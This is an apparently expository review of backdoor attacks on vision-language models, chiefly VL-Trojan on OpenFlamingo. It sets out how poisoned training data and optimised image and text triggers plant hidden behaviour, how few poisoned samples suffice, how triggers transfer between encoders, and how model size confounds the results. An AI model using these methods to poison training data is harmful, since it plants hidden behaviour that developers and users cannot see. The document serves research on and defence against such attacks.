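# Backdoors in vision-language models across model sizes and few-shot prompts

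## Backdoors, model size and few-shot prompts: the basics

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model during training and that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. In *VL-Trojan*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2024) planted a backdoor in a model that captions photographs. The model described ordinary pictures correctly, but when a picture contained a small pattern that the researchers had computed, it described a banana, whatever the photograph showed. The researchers chose the banana arbitrarily, and in other runs they used turtles, telephones and bicycles as targets, with varying success.

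Captioning models of this kind are vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and produce text. Developers release them in families that can range from about two billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to more than two hundred billion. Users can also put a few worked examples in the prompt before the real question. An experiment on one model with no examples in the prompt therefore doesn't show whether the same attack would implant a backdoor in a larger or smaller model, or whether the backdoor would still work when the prompt includes examples.

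### The parts of a vision-language model

A VLM has three parts in the account that Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, gives. The image encoder turns a picture into feature vectors, lists of numbers that summarise its content. Many encoders cut the picture into small squares, for instance 16 by 16 pixels, and produce one vector per square. The connector passes those vectors on in a form that the language model can use. The language model then writes the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For an image x and a question q, with encoder E, connector P and language model M, the probability of the k-th token is

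p(oₖ | o₁…oₖ₋₁, x, q) = M(oₖ | P(E(x)), q, o₁…oₖ₋₁)

in the notation of Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*. The image enters the formula only as E(x). A pattern that barely changes the encoder's output gives the later parts very little to react to.

Developers usually start with an encoder and a language model that are already trained, then train a connector to fit them together. They differ in how much else they train. In *Flamingo*, Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022) froze the encoder and the language model, so training left their parameters unchanged. LLaVA, an open model from 2023, was trained in two stages, first the connector alone and then the connector and the language model together, as *Multimodal Foundation Models* (2023) describes. Newer models go further. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical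 Report* (2025), the Qwen Team trained only the connector for one stage and then trained every part of Qwen3-VL, including the encoder.

Freezing the vision encoder during fine-tuning seems to matter little for ordinary accuracy. In *From Seeing to Thinking* (2026), the average score of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL stayed between 68.22% and 68.63% under different freezing schedules. Freezing may matter much more for a backdoor, since a frozen encoder cannot adapt its features to a new pattern. Backdoor studies differ in which parameters they train. Zhang and colleagues fine-tune only the connector of LLaVA-1.5, while *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark that compares twelve attacks, updates all parameters by default.

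### Two ways of joining images to text

Flamingo and its open replication, OpenFlamingo, use cross-attention. In attention, a language model weighs other tokens as it computes the next one. Cross-attention applies the same operation to separate image features. In Flamingo, a module called a resampler first compresses each image to 64 vectors. New layers between the language model's existing layers then apply cross-attention to these vectors. Each new layer has a gate that starts at zero, so before training the model gives the same output as the original language model. A mask lets each text token attend directly only to the image just before it. Earlier images can still influence the token, but only through the text.

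LLaVA and the Qwen-VL models put image tokens into the same sequence as the words, not in a separate store. LLaVA, introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), multiplies the image features by a trained matrix to produce vectors with the same dimensions as those that stand for words. Qwen2.5-VL uses a small neural network instead of the matrix. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes Qwen2.5-VL's image vectors as going into the context like those of any other token. *NVLM* (2024) calls this the decoder-only design and attributes its popularity mainly to its simplicity.

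*Building and better understanding vision-language models* (2024) reports a comparison in which cross-attention clearly outperformed the other design when the encoder and language model were frozen, but did worse when parts of both were fine-tuned.

The two designs differ in how a trigger can affect the answer. In models that put images and words in one sequence, the two compete for the same attention. Zhang and colleagues trace backdoors in these models to image tokens that draw attention away from the text prompt ("attention stealing"). In a cross-attention model, image features enter through separate layers, so a finding about one design may not hold for the other.

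### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

An attacker can plant a backdoor by tampering with the training data, without access to the model itself. Developers teach VLMs to follow instructions by fine-tuning them on triplets of an image, an instruction and a response. These triplets are laborious to collect, and Liang and colleagues point out that many developers get them from outside suppliers or generate them through other companies' services. An attacker who can insert samples into this data takes a clean triplet, adds the trigger to the image, the instruction or both, and replaces the response with the chosen answer.

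Fine-tuning then runs as usual, adjusting the parameters to minimise the average of −log p(response | image, instruction) over all the triplets, clean and poisoned. This trains the model to give ordinary answers on clean samples and the attacker's answer on poisoned ones. Because the trigger distinguishes the poisoned samples, the model learns to associate it with the attacker's answer. This only works if the model can distinguish triggered inputs from clean ones. If the language model receives nearly the same input for a triggered photograph as for a clean one, the two kinds of sample push the same parameters in opposite directions.

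*BackdoorVLM* calls this a data-level attack and distinguishes it from training-level attacks, in which the attacker also controls fine-tuning and can change its objective. Both differ from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to mislead a model that nobody has tampered with. Poisoning is a fairly small part of the literature. In *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026) tabulate 65 works, 11 of which target training.

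Many of the image triggers in these experiments come from older research on image classifiers. They include a stamped patch (BadNets), a second image blended faintly over the first (Blended) and a wave-like signal across the picture (SIG). These conventional triggers are not tailored to the VLM's encoder, whereas Liang and colleagues optimised the banana pattern against the encoder of the model they attacked.

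### Measuring a backdoor

The poisoning rate is the share of training samples that carry the trigger and the attacker's answer. Liang and colleagues poisoned 116 samples, or 0.5% of their captioning dataset, which implies a total of about 23,200 samples (116 ÷ 0.005). The same 116 samples were 0.16% of a second, larger dataset. Zhang and colleagues poisoned 1,500 of 3,000 samples, or 50%. Compared with Liang's captioning dataset, that is about 13 times as many poisoned samples but 100 times the poisoning rate, so comparing studies requires both figures.

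The attack success rate (ASR) is the percentage of triggered test inputs that produce the attacker's chosen output. If a tester adds the trigger to 1,000 photographs and 940 of the captions mention a banana, the ASR is 94%. The ASR means little without a baseline, which is how often an unpoisoned model produces the same output. One attack in *BackdoorVLM* aims to make a model comply with harmful requests when the input contains the trigger. With a BadNets patch as the trigger, the poisoned LLaVA-1.5 complied in 32.3% of cases, but the original model complied in 35.6% without any trigger, so the 32.3% is not evidence of even partial success. The ASR is easier to interpret for banana captions, because an unpoisoned model almost never produces one by accident.

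Clean performance is the model's score on inputs without a trigger. The score is accuracy for visual questions and usually CIDEr for captions. CIDEr measures agreement with captions people wrote for the same image, and it can exceed 100. A good backdoor keeps clean performance close to that of a model fine-tuned on clean data. Comparing with the original model can be misleading. In *BackdoorVLM*, the CIDEr score of Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 37.6 to about 138 after poisoned fine-tuning, presumably because the fine-tuning data included captions from the same dataset as the test.

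### Few-shot prompts with images

A few-shot prompt contains a handful of demonstrations, worked examples that come before the real question. Wang and Li (2026), in *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?*, write the model's answer as

Ŷ = M((I₁, Q₁, Y₁), …, (Iₙ, Qₙ, Yₙ), (I, Q))

where each demonstration has an image I, a question Q and a correct answer Y, and the last pair is the question to answer. For captioning, a demonstration is simply a photograph followed by its caption. The model's parameters stay as they are.

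A zero-shot prompt nominally has no demonstrations, but Alayrac and colleagues included two examples without their images in theirs, and Gao, Awadalla and colleagues (2023), in *OpenFlamingo*, kept the convention. Demonstrations help these models. On COCO, a standard captioning dataset, the 9-billion-parameter OpenFlamingo's CIDEr score rose from 79.5 zero-shot to 89.0 with four demonstrations and 99.5 with 32.

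It is less certain how much of that help comes from the images. Dos Santos, Colombini and Avila (2025), in *What do vision-language models see in the context?*, replaced the demonstration images with black rectangles and found that most of their seven models captioned about as well as before, which suggests that the models relied mainly on the example captions. LLaVA-1.5, whose training data paired each text with a single image, could not use demonstrations at all, and its score fell to zero with eight or more. Wang and Li posed the same puzzles in words and in pictures. With four demonstrations, Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached 88.4% accuracy on the puzzles in words but only 63.6% on those in pictures.

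Newer and larger models benefit more from demonstrations. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on pictures that contradict what they have learned to expect, such as a peacock with three legs. Sixteen demonstrations raised accuracy on these pictures by 27.2 percentage points in the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and by 15.1 points in the 32-billion-parameter version, with smaller gains in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions. Attention also shifted towards the relevant part of the image. The effect of demonstrations depends on model size even when no backdoor is present, so results from a small 2023 model may be a poor guide to how a large 2026 model behaves.

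The abstract of Liang and colleagues' 2024 paper describes the attack as robust in "few-shot in-context reasoning scenarios", and the journal version, *VL-Trojan* (2025), repeats the phrase. "Reasoning" here means producing an answer with demonstrations in the prompt, not writing out intermediate steps first, as in a chain of thought. The prompts in the 2024 paper lead straight from the instruction to the answer. Models that do write out their steps, such as the "thinking" variants of Qwen3-VL, are a separate case.

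### What "robust across scales" can mean

The claim that a backdoor is robust across model scales can mean any of three things, and evidence about one is of little use for judging the others.

To test whether a poisoned dataset works on models of different sizes, researchers fine-tune each size separately on the same data and compare the attack success rates (ASRs). Each model acquires its own backdoor in its own training run, so nothing passes from the small model to the large one. Liang and colleagues ran this kind of test on three sizes of OpenFlamingo.

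A test at a single poisoning rate cannot show whether the amount of poison an attacker needs changes with model size. Suppose 116 poisoned samples bring both a small and a large model to an ASR of 99%. This could happen even if 20 samples were enough for the large model and the small one needed 100. Scores near the maximum hide such differences, which is called a ceiling effect. To detect them, researchers need to lower the rate step by step at every model size. Liang and colleagues varied the rate between 0.1% and 1%, but only on the smallest model.

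An image trigger fitted to one encoder may not affect the features of another. When Liang and colleagues used triggers fitted to a smaller and a larger encoder from the same family as the victim's, the attack succeeded on only about 1% of inputs. Success depended on the match between trigger and encoder, and triggers fitted to the larger encoder worked no better than those fitted to the smaller one.

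OpenFlamingo uses the same vision encoder at every size, so comparing its sizes mainly varies the language model and the layers that connect it to the image. Some other model families also vary the encoder. Qwen3-VL pairs its 2- and 4-billion-parameter models with a 300-million-parameter encoder and, by default, its larger models with a 400-million-parameter one. Because the encoder changes between the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, a trigger could be stronger or weaker in the larger model for reasons unrelated to the size of the language model.

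Unlike changing the model's size, adding demonstrations alters only the prompt of a model that has already been trained. A tester can give one backdoored model no demonstrations, then two, then four, and any difference in ASR must come from the prompts or from chance in generating the answers. Comparisons between sizes lack this control because each size needs its own training run. The model's size is also fixed before the backdoor exists, whereas anyone who writes the prompt can add clean demonstrations later, without access to the parameters or the training data. Liang and colleagues suggest this as a possible defence.

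## VL-Trojan: a backdoor learned behind a frozen image encoder

Liang and colleagues designed VL-Trojan around OpenFlamingo's frozen image encoder. Because the encoder cannot adapt to a new pattern, the attacker has to find one that it already reacts to strongly. The researchers also varied the model's size and the number of demonstrations.

### What the attacker knows and controls

The attacker in the 2024 preprint can poison data but cannot otherwise influence training. The attacker has a copy of the victim's image encoder, including its parameters, but knows nothing about the language model or the connector.

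It is fairly realistic to assume the attacker has a copy of the encoder, because OpenFlamingo uses a public one, CLIP ViT-L/14. CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025) make the same assumption in *MTAttack*, reasoning that developers often build public encoders such as CLIP into their models unchanged, even when the rest of the model is proprietary. Liang and colleagues also consider a "black-box" attacker who doesn't have the victim's encoder and must design the triggers on a substitute.

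The two training datasets, each with 116 poisoned samples, came from the MIMIC-IT collection. The smaller, LADD, contains image descriptions. The larger, Spot the Difference, has about 72,500 samples (116 ÷ 0.0016), each a pair of pictures with a question about how they differ. In its poisoned samples, Liang and colleagues put the image trigger in one picture of the pair, and the false response was that only that picture showed a banana.

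Fine-tuning updated only the resampler and the cross-attention layers, using batches of 16 samples for three epochs. On LADD, with a poisoning rate of 0.5%, about 12 out of every 13 batches contained no poisoned samples. The model therefore had to learn the backdoor from rare examples while training almost entirely on ordinary captions.

### Two answers to one input

Let x be a clean photograph, x̂ the same photograph with a trigger, and E the frozen encoder. If E(x̂) is almost equal to E(x), clean and poisoned samples pull the model towards two different answers, and a simple calculation shows where it ends up. Suppose that a share r of these indistinguishable samples have the attacker's answer, and let p be the probability that the model gives that answer. Apart from a constant, the average loss is

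−(1 − r) log(1 − p) − r log p

and it is lowest when p = r. With r = 0.005, a perfectly trained model would give the attacker's answer about once in 200 attempts, with or without the trigger. That is useless as a backdoor.

Liang and colleagues illustrate the problem with plots of image features. Clean and triggered images formed two separate clusters when they let the encoder train, but when they froze it, the features of images with a conventional trigger largely overlapped with those of clean images. They therefore searched for a trigger that would make the frozen encoder produce two separate clusters.

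### Fitting the triggers

For the image trigger, Liang and colleagues trained a small generator network to produce a pattern that minimises a weighted sum of two terms. The first is for separation:

L₁ = average of [cos(E(x̂), E(x)) + cos(E(x̂), T(y))]

Here T is CLIP's text encoder, y is the correct caption, and cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Minimising L₁ moves the features of a triggered photograph away from those of the clean original and the correct caption.

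The second term is for clustering:

L₂ = −average of cos(E(x̂ᵢ), E(x̂ⱼ))

where x̂ᵢ and x̂ⱼ are different photographs with the same trigger. Minimising L₂ makes triggered photographs look alike to the encoder, whatever they show.

Neither term involves bananas. The trigger only has to move an image to an unusual place in the encoder's feature space, and fine-tuning then attaches the attacker's answer to that place. Wang and colleagues argue for this explanation. In their plots, triggered images lie far from both clean images and real images of the target, yet the attack succeeds. They count VL-Trojan among the methods that pull triggered images towards the target, but the objective in the 2024 preprint has no term that does this.

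The text trigger is a short string of characters added to the instruction. Liang and colleagues built it one character at a time, looking for the string that made a text encoder's representation of the altered instruction as different as possible from that of the original. The search uses only the text encoder's outputs, so the attacker doesn't need to know its parameters.

### Results without demonstrations

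Liang and colleagues compared VL-Trojan with five conventional triggers on the captioning datasets COCO and Flickr-30K. The five were BadNets, Blended, SIG, ISSBA (which hides a pattern in the image by steganography) and FTrojan (which alters the image's frequency components). The table gives the ASR in percent.

| Trigger | Trained on LADD, tested on COCO | Trained on LADD, tested on Flickr-30K | Trained on Spot the Difference, tested on COCO | Trained on Spot the Difference, tested on Flickr-30K |
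|---|---|---|---|---|
| VL-Trojan | 99.82 | 99.90 | 99.98 | 99.90 |
| BadNets | 37.30 | 52.80 | 26.80 | 35.90 |
| Blended | 30.72 | 24.50 | 37.18 | 32.00 |
| ISSBA | 10.36 | 12.10 | 2.08 | 2.10 |
| SIG | 0.88 | 0.20 | 2.32 | 3.40 |
| FTrojan | 0.78 | 0.10 | 1.42 | 1.20 |

The backdoor carried over from one task to another. A model that learned it only while comparing pairs of pictures also mentioned bananas when captioning single photographs.

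In this comparison, VL-Trojan used both an image trigger and a text trigger, while the conventional attacks used only image triggers. The text trigger doesn't explain the gap, because VL-Trojan reached 99.94% on COCO with the image trigger alone.

Clean performance hardly changed. After training on LADD, the poisoned model's CIDEr score on COCO was 87.19, against 87.17 for a model trained on clean data. After training on Spot the Difference, it was 104.93 against 106.47. Liang and colleagues measured the ASR with the conversational prompt format from fine-tuning but CIDEr with OpenFlamingo's usual captioning format, so the two scores come from somewhat different prompts. They also don't report the spread over repeated training runs, which matters for differences of one or two points but hardly for a gap of 60.

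### How much poison each trigger needs

On the 3-billion-parameter OpenFlamingo, VL-Trojan's attack success rate (ASR) exceeded 80% at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, or 23 samples. The conventional triggers had an ASR close to zero at the same poisoning rate. As the poisoning rate rose towards 1%, the ASR rose and the score on clean images fell.

The 80% applies to the banana sentence. The ASR changed when Liang and colleagues used other objects as targets at the same rate, and it tended to fall as they lengthened the target response from one word to six.

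BadNets' ASR on COCO rose from 0.66% at a poisoning rate of 0.25% (58 samples) to 37.30% at 0.5% (116 samples). The frozen encoder therefore passes on a weak signal from the BadNets patch, and the rest of the model needs more poisoned examples to learn it.

The experiments in *BackdoorVLM* support this reading. By default, they freeze the encoder and train all parameters of the projector and the language model. In one test, the attacker's goal was to make LLaVA-1.5 refuse to answer when an image contained a BadNets patch. The attack never succeeded with about 200 poisoned samples, but it succeeded in 99.3% of cases with 1,000, a poisoning rate of 5%. Training the encoder as well raised the success rate only to 99.9%.

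Freezing the encoder mattered more when the attacker wanted the model to answer as if every picture were the Mona Lisa. The attack success rate was 59.5% with a frozen encoder and 98.4% when every part of the model was trainable. A frozen encoder makes a conventional trigger less effective, and how much less depends on the attacker's goal. OpenFlamingo may be harder to attack than LLaVA-1.5 because its language model is frozen too.

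### Does feature separation explain the success?

Liang and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter model with different versions of the trigger to find out which part of the attack mattered. They used a low poisoning rate, 0.25%, so that attack success rates would be far enough below 100% for most differences to show.

| Trigger | ASR on COCO (%) | ASR on Flickr-30K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.66 | 0.10 |
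| Image trigger, separation only | 88.96 | 89.30 |
| Image trigger, clustering only | 16.64 | 21.10 |
| Image trigger, separation and clustering | 96.68 | 98.30 |
| Text trigger only | 0.96 | 0.10 |
| Full image trigger and text trigger | 97.86 | 98.50 |

Separating the triggered images from the clean ones accounts for most of the effect. Clustering the triggered images does much less on its own, probably because a tight group helps little if it is mixed in with the clean images. Adding clustering to separation gives another 7.7 points on COCO. The text trigger adds about one point, which could be chance.

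This is good evidence that optimising for separation produces a strong trigger, but weaker evidence that separation explains why some triggers work and others fail. Liang and colleagues plot the separation but don't report a distance for each trigger, so readers can't check whether the ASR rises steadily with that distance.

In one set of experiments, *BackdoorVLM* independently tested VL-Trojan by training models on samples with both an image trigger and a text trigger, plus counterexamples that had only one trigger and a normal answer. A model had to detect both triggers to do well. After this training, LLaVA-1.5 refused in 9.3% of cases when given VL-Trojan's text trigger alone, and in 98.8% when the optimised image patch was added. With a BadNets patch of random noise and a simple trigger word, it refused in 79.1% of cases for the word alone and 81.7% for both. LLaVA-1.5 could detect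 the optimised patch through its frozen encoder, but it got almost no information from the random one.

The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of optimising the patch, because the random patch appeared in a different place each time while the optimised patch stayed in one corner. The fixed position may have made the optimised patch easier to learn. The optimised patch's advantage also nearly vanished on Qwen2.5-VL, where adding the random patch raised the refusal rate from 9.8% to 93.6%.

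Wang and colleagues' tests show that a trigger can work well without optimisation. They poisoned 400 images and spread each trigger, including their version of VL-Trojan's, over the whole picture. On LLaVA-1.5, VL-Trojan scored 99.90% on Flickr-30K and 98.80% on COCO. Blended did just as well, with 99.80% and 99.50%. SIG scored about 93% on both, so its weakness in the 2024 results, where it scored under 1% on OpenFlamingo after training on LADD, was specific to that setting. WaNet, which slightly warps the image, scored 3.30% and 0%. These results are compatible with the separation account, since a pattern laid over the whole picture may move the features far enough by itself.

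Other results are hard to explain by separation alone. On Qwen2.5-VL, Wang and colleagues measured an ASR of 4.0% for VL-Trojan on Flickr-30K and 99.5% on COCO. They then kept the Flickr-30K trigger fixed and changed only the answer that the attacker wanted:

- a description of a particular person: 4.0%
- a description of a road sign: 8.7%
- an offer of harmful help: 53.3%
- a link to a website: 76.2%

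The trigger had the same initial effect on the encoder in all four cases, so the difference must come from what the model learned afterwards. Some answers seem easier to attach to a trigger than others, as the results with objects other than the banana had already suggested. Separation looks close to necessary for an image trigger to work, but it isn't sufficient.

Liang and colleagues had proposed transforming images before training to disturb the poisoned features. Wang and colleagues also tested this defence. They planted four VL-Trojan triggers in LLaVA-1.5, each with its own target, and applied JPEG compression to the training images. The ASR fell from 92.18% to 35.10%, but in another 62.93% of cases the model produced another trigger's target. Compression made the triggers hard to tell apart, but about 98% of triggered images still set off some backdoor, so a defender who looked only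 at the ASR would greatly overestimate the protection.

The trigger's position in the image may also matter. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models from Domain Shift*, placed triggers in the image regions that contribute most to the model's answer. In experiments on OpenFlamingo and two other models, their attack reached an ASR of 97% at a poisoning rate of 0.2%. VL-Trojan optimizes the trigger's pattern but doesn't choose its position in this way.

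### Triggers fitted to the wrong encoder

For the black-box attacker, Liang and colleagues tried three substitute encoders, all from the CLIP family, with 116 poisoned samples from LADD.

| Encoder used to fit the trigger | Image trigger only, ASR on COCO (%) | Image and text triggers, ASR on COCO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 (the victim's own) | 99.94 | 99.82 |
| ViT-B/16 | 1.10 | 97.72 |
| ViT-H/14 | 0.68 | 99.64 |
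| RN50 | 64.62 | 99.78 |

The two failed triggers did worse than an ordinary BadNets patch, which is not fitted to any encoder and scored 37.30% with the same number of poisoned samples. Yet RN50 gave a much better trigger than either of the other substitutes, although it is a convolutional network and the victim's encoder is a transformer. If similar architecture were what made a trigger transfer, one would expect RN50 to do worse than the others. Liang and colleagues do not explain this exception, and one trigger per encoder is too few to tell whether it reflects a real property of RN50 or luck.

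Adding the text trigger brought the ASR to about 98% or more with every substitute. Since the image triggers from ViT-B/16 and ViT-H/14 did almost nothing alone, the text trigger must account for most of the ASR in those two cases. This seems to contradict the component test, where the text trigger alone reached an ASR of only 0.96%. However, the poisoning rate was 0.5% here and 0.25% in the component test, and Liang and colleagues conclude that the text trigger needs a relatively high rate. They don't report a run with only the text trigger at 0.5%, which would have tested this directly.

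*BackdoorVLM* found that LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL relied entirely on the text trigger after training on VL-Trojan's two triggers together, without counterexamples. Both models refused in 100% of cases when only the text trigger was present and never when only the image trigger was present. The language models were trainable in these experiments, which may have made the text trigger easier to learn than in OpenFlamingo.

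A high ASR for a combined trigger is therefore not evidence that the image part works. In VL-Trojan's tests on OpenFlamingo, the image trigger alone succeeded reliably only when the attacker had the victim's own encoder.

### The lead over earlier attacks

Liang and colleagues reported in the preprint that VL-Trojan beat the baselines by 62.52 percentage points, the difference between its 99.82% on COCO and the 37.30% for BadNets, the best conventional trigger in that test. In the abstract of the 2025 journal version, they give the lead as 15.68%.

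If the new figure is also a lead in percentage points, the competitor scored at most 84.32%, because no attack can score above 100%. No conventional trigger in the preprint's main comparisons scored above 52.80%, so either the competitor did far better than those triggers or VL-Trojan did far worse than in the preprint.

The abstract also describes the image method as "active reshaping of poisoned features", where the preprint had isolating and clustering, and adds "architectures" to the conditions under which the attack is robust. Tests on more architectures could easily have reduced the lead. In Wang and colleagues' experiments on LLaVA-1.5, Blended and VL-Trojan performed almost equally well. But Liang and colleagues don't identify the competitor, dataset or model behind the 15.68% in the abstract, so a stronger baseline, a different victim model or a change in the method could also explain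 the smaller lead.

The 62.52-point lead is best read as a result for OpenFlamingo with 116 poisoned samples. The lead was larger with fewer poisoned samples, because BadNets stopped working before VL-Trojan did. At a poisoning rate of 0.25%, the lead was about 97 points.

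## OpenFlamingo at three model sizes

Liang and colleagues also ran VL-Trojan and conventional attacks on OpenFlamingo models with 3, 4 and 9 billion parameters (3B, 4B and 9B), fine-tuning each model separately on poisoned data. In most cases the attack success rate (ASR) was higher on the 9B model than on the 3B. Some attacks, including BadNets, succeeded more often on the 4B model than on the 9B. VL-Trojan's ASR was high at all three sizes.

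Liang and colleagues infer from the difference between the 3B and 9B models that larger models are more vulnerable to backdoor attacks. They take the 4B results as a sign that the language model's architecture matters too. They present the ASRs in a chart and don't give the size of any difference in the text.

The preprint's model labels are inconsistent. The chart's caption lists 3B, 4B and 9B, the text lists 3B, 7B and 9B, and a table of architectures calls the largest model 7B. The OpenFlamingo release contains no 7B model. The 7B in the table probably comes from MPT-7B, the largest model's language model, and the 7B in the text is probably a mistake for 4B.

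The experiment is fairly good evidence that VL-Trojan works on different OpenFlamingo models, but much weaker evidence that vulnerability grows with size, because the three models differ in several other ways.

### What changes between the models

Because all three models share one frozen image encoder, differences in ASR must come from the connector, the language model or chance. An attacker who has fitted an image trigger to this encoder can also use the trigger without knowing which of the three models the victim will train.

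The other parts vary. *OPENFLAMINGO V2* (Awadalla and Gao, 2023) lists the language model used at each size, and Gao and colleagues describe the connector and its training. The parameter counts come from *Vision-Language Foundation Models as Effective Robot Imitators* (2023), a study in which researchers fine-tuned OpenFlamingo models to control a simulated robot.

| | 3B | 4B | 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
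| Language model | MPT-1B (Instruct) | RedPajama-3B (Instruct) | MPT-7B |
| Language model tuned on written instructions | Yes | Yes | No |
| Language-model layers with cross-attention | Every layer | Every 2nd layer | Every 4th layer |
| Trainable parameters, rounded | 1 billion | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| Embeddings of the markers for images and text breaks | Trained | Random and frozen | Trained |
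| Synthetic data from ChatGPT in the original training | No | Yes | No |

The language model grows sevenfold from the smallest model to the largest, while the number of trainable parameters stays about the same, though rounding could hide a moderate increase. In the original Flamingo, Alayrac and colleagues used 1.4 billion parameters for the cross-attention layers of the 3B model and 1.8 billion for those of the 9B model, plus about 200 million for the resampler at each size. The trained parts thus grew by about 25% while the language model grew fivefold. In *Otter*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained about 1.3 billion parameters when they fine-tuned an earlier 9B OpenFlamingo, but their count includes the language model's input and output embeddings.

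Because the encoder and the language model are frozen, fine-tuning can only store the backdoor in the connector. Liang and colleagues therefore compared connectors of similar size attached to increasingly large frozen language models. Size could have a different effect when developers also train the language model. *BackdoorVLM* found that fine-tuning almost any major component can plant a backdoor, so an attack on such a model would have more components to target.

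The spacing of the cross-attention layers is harder to separate from size. It widens with every increase in size in OpenFlamingo, so no selection of the released models can vary size while keeping spacing constant. Image features enter the language model at every layer in the 3B model but only at every fourth layer in the 9B model. Alayrac and colleagues chose Flamingo's spacing mainly to balance memory use and performance. Wider spacing gives a trigger fewer points at which to influence the text, but each cross-attention layer is also larger in the 9B model, and it isn't clear which difference matters more for a backdoor.

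### Size or instruction tuning?

Liang and colleagues treat the 3B and 9B models as one architecture at two scales, since both use MPT language models. But they chose a version of the 3B model whose language model was trained to follow written instructions, and the 9B model's was not.

The robot experiments show how this mismatch can affect a comparison. The researchers trained the same parts of OpenFlamingo as Liang and colleagues did, plus a small module that outputs the robot's movements. The robot received up to five instructions in a row, and the score was the average number it completed. The 9B model scored 3.97. The 3B model scored 3.94 with an ordinary language model and 4.09 with an instruction-tuned one. Whether the larger model scores higher therefore depends on which 3B model it is compared with, although differences this small may be due to chance.

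The captioning gap between model sizes also depends on which 3B model is used. With four demonstrations on COCO, Gao and colleagues measured CIDEr scores of 89.0 for the 9B model, 77.3 for the ordinary 3B model and 82.7 for the instruction-tuned 3B model. The larger model's apparent advantage is 11.7 points over the ordinary 3B model and 6.3 over the instruction-tuned one.

Neither result shows whether instruction tuning makes a backdoor easier or harder to plant. A tuned language model might hold more firmly to the user's instruction, or it might pick up a new pattern of response more quickly. A simple formula shows why the three OpenFlamingo models can't settle the matter. Suppose that

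ASR = a + b·s + c·R + d·T

where s is the logarithm of the language model's size, R is 1 for a RedPajama model and 0 for an MPT model, and T is 1 for an instruction-tuned model and 0 otherwise. Three models give three equations, but there are four unknowns. Subtracting the 3B equation from the 9B equation leaves

ASR(9B) − ASR(3B) = b·(s₉ − s₃) − d

so a higher ASR on the 9B model could mean that size helps the attack (b is positive) or that instruction tuning hinders it (d is negative). The 4B model doesn't resolve this, because it is the only one with a RedPajama language model and so adds the unknown c. Including the spacing of the cross-attention layers would add a fifth unknown.

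### Why BadNets may have done better on the 4B model

The architecture of the language model could explain BadNets' result on the 4B model, as Liang and colleagues suggest. The choice of language model matters for ordinary tasks. When Gao and colleagues tested models on visual questions partway through training, replacing OPT-1.3B with the instruction-tuned MPT-1B, both with about a billion parameters, raised zero-shot accuracy from 32.8% to 41.9%. Moving from MPT-1B to MPT-7B, which is about seven times larger, raised it by less, to 47.4%.

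OpenFlamingo uses markers to show where each image occurs and where its text ends. In the 4B model, the embeddings of these markers stayed frozen at their random initial values. When Gao and colleagues trained a small model with and without frozen embeddings, freezing them lowered its zero-shot CIDEr score on COCO by 4.6 points and its accuracy on visual questions by 12.1 percentage points. The 4B model often does worse than the 3B model on ordinary benchmarks, so ability does not consistently increase with size across the OpenFlamingo models.

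After fine-tuning for the robot, the instruction-tuned 4B model also did worse than either the 3B or the 9B model that Liang and colleagues attacked, completing 3.79 instructions on average. An older 9B OpenFlamingo with a LLaMA language model completed only 2.79, against 3.97 for the MPT version. These two 9B models differ far more than the newer models of different sizes do. The LLaMA version was an earlier release, so the language model may not be the only cause.

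BadNets became more effective on the model that tends to learn ordinary tasks less well. This counts against the idea that a model that learns everything better always learns backdoors better, but the evidence is weak because it is a single result without repeated runs.

### How much could be chance?

Some of the uncertainty comes from the choice of test images, and it is small. Every ASR on COCO in the preprint's tables is a multiple of 0.02%, which fits a test set of 5,000 images. For an ASR of 37.3%, the standard error would then be

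√(0.373 × 0.627 ÷ 5,000) ≈ 0.0068

or about 0.7 percentage points. A difference of five points between two models would be well outside this range.

Differences between training runs could be much larger. A second run might poison a different set of 116 photographs or show them to the model in a different order. Liang and colleagues mention no repeated runs and give no error bars. This probably matters most for BadNets. Its ASR on the 3B model climbed steeply between 58 and 116 poisoned samples, so a slightly luckier selection could plausibly change the ASR by many points, perhaps enough to reverse the order of the 4B and 9B models.

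If size made no difference, the 9B model would still come out ahead of the 3B model about half the time for any one attack. Liang and colleagues ran every attack on the same pair of models, so the results aren't independent, and agreement among most of them is weaker evidence of a size effect than it may seem. Any peculiarity that makes this particular 9B model quick to learn rare patterns would help every trigger. Testing more triggers or repeating the poisoning does little to fix this, because evidence about larger models in general requires testing more models.

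### The case for robustness

The three models differ in many ways, which weakens the claim about a trend but strengthens the claim that VL-Trojan is robust. The attack worked with two families of language model, with and without instruction tuning, and with three spacings of the cross-attention layers. This fits the feature-separation explanation, since only the encoder stayed the same.

VL-Trojan's default attack combines an image trigger with a text trigger, though, and the chart doesn't separate their effects. In the component test on the 3B model, the image trigger accounted for almost all of the attack's success, but Liang and colleagues don't report such a test for the 4B and 9B models. A larger language model might learn the text trigger more easily, and in *BackdoorVLM*, attacks involving text exceeded an ASR of 90% in most scenarios at a poisoning rate of 1%. The high ASR on the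 9B model therefore doesn't show that the image trigger alone would work there.

VL-Trojan's scores are too close to the maximum to show whether there is a trend across model sizes, so the inference about vulnerability depends on the results for conventional triggers.

### A cleaner test of size

Researchers could remove part of the confounding with existing models. The OpenFlamingo release includes the 3B and 4B models both with and without instruction tuning. Comparing the 3B model without instruction tuning to the 9B model would remove the difference in tuning, and comparing the two 3B versions would measure the effect of tuning. Training each of the five released models five times would take 25 runs per trigger, which seems feasible given that Liang and colleagues ran their experiments on a single A100 GPU.

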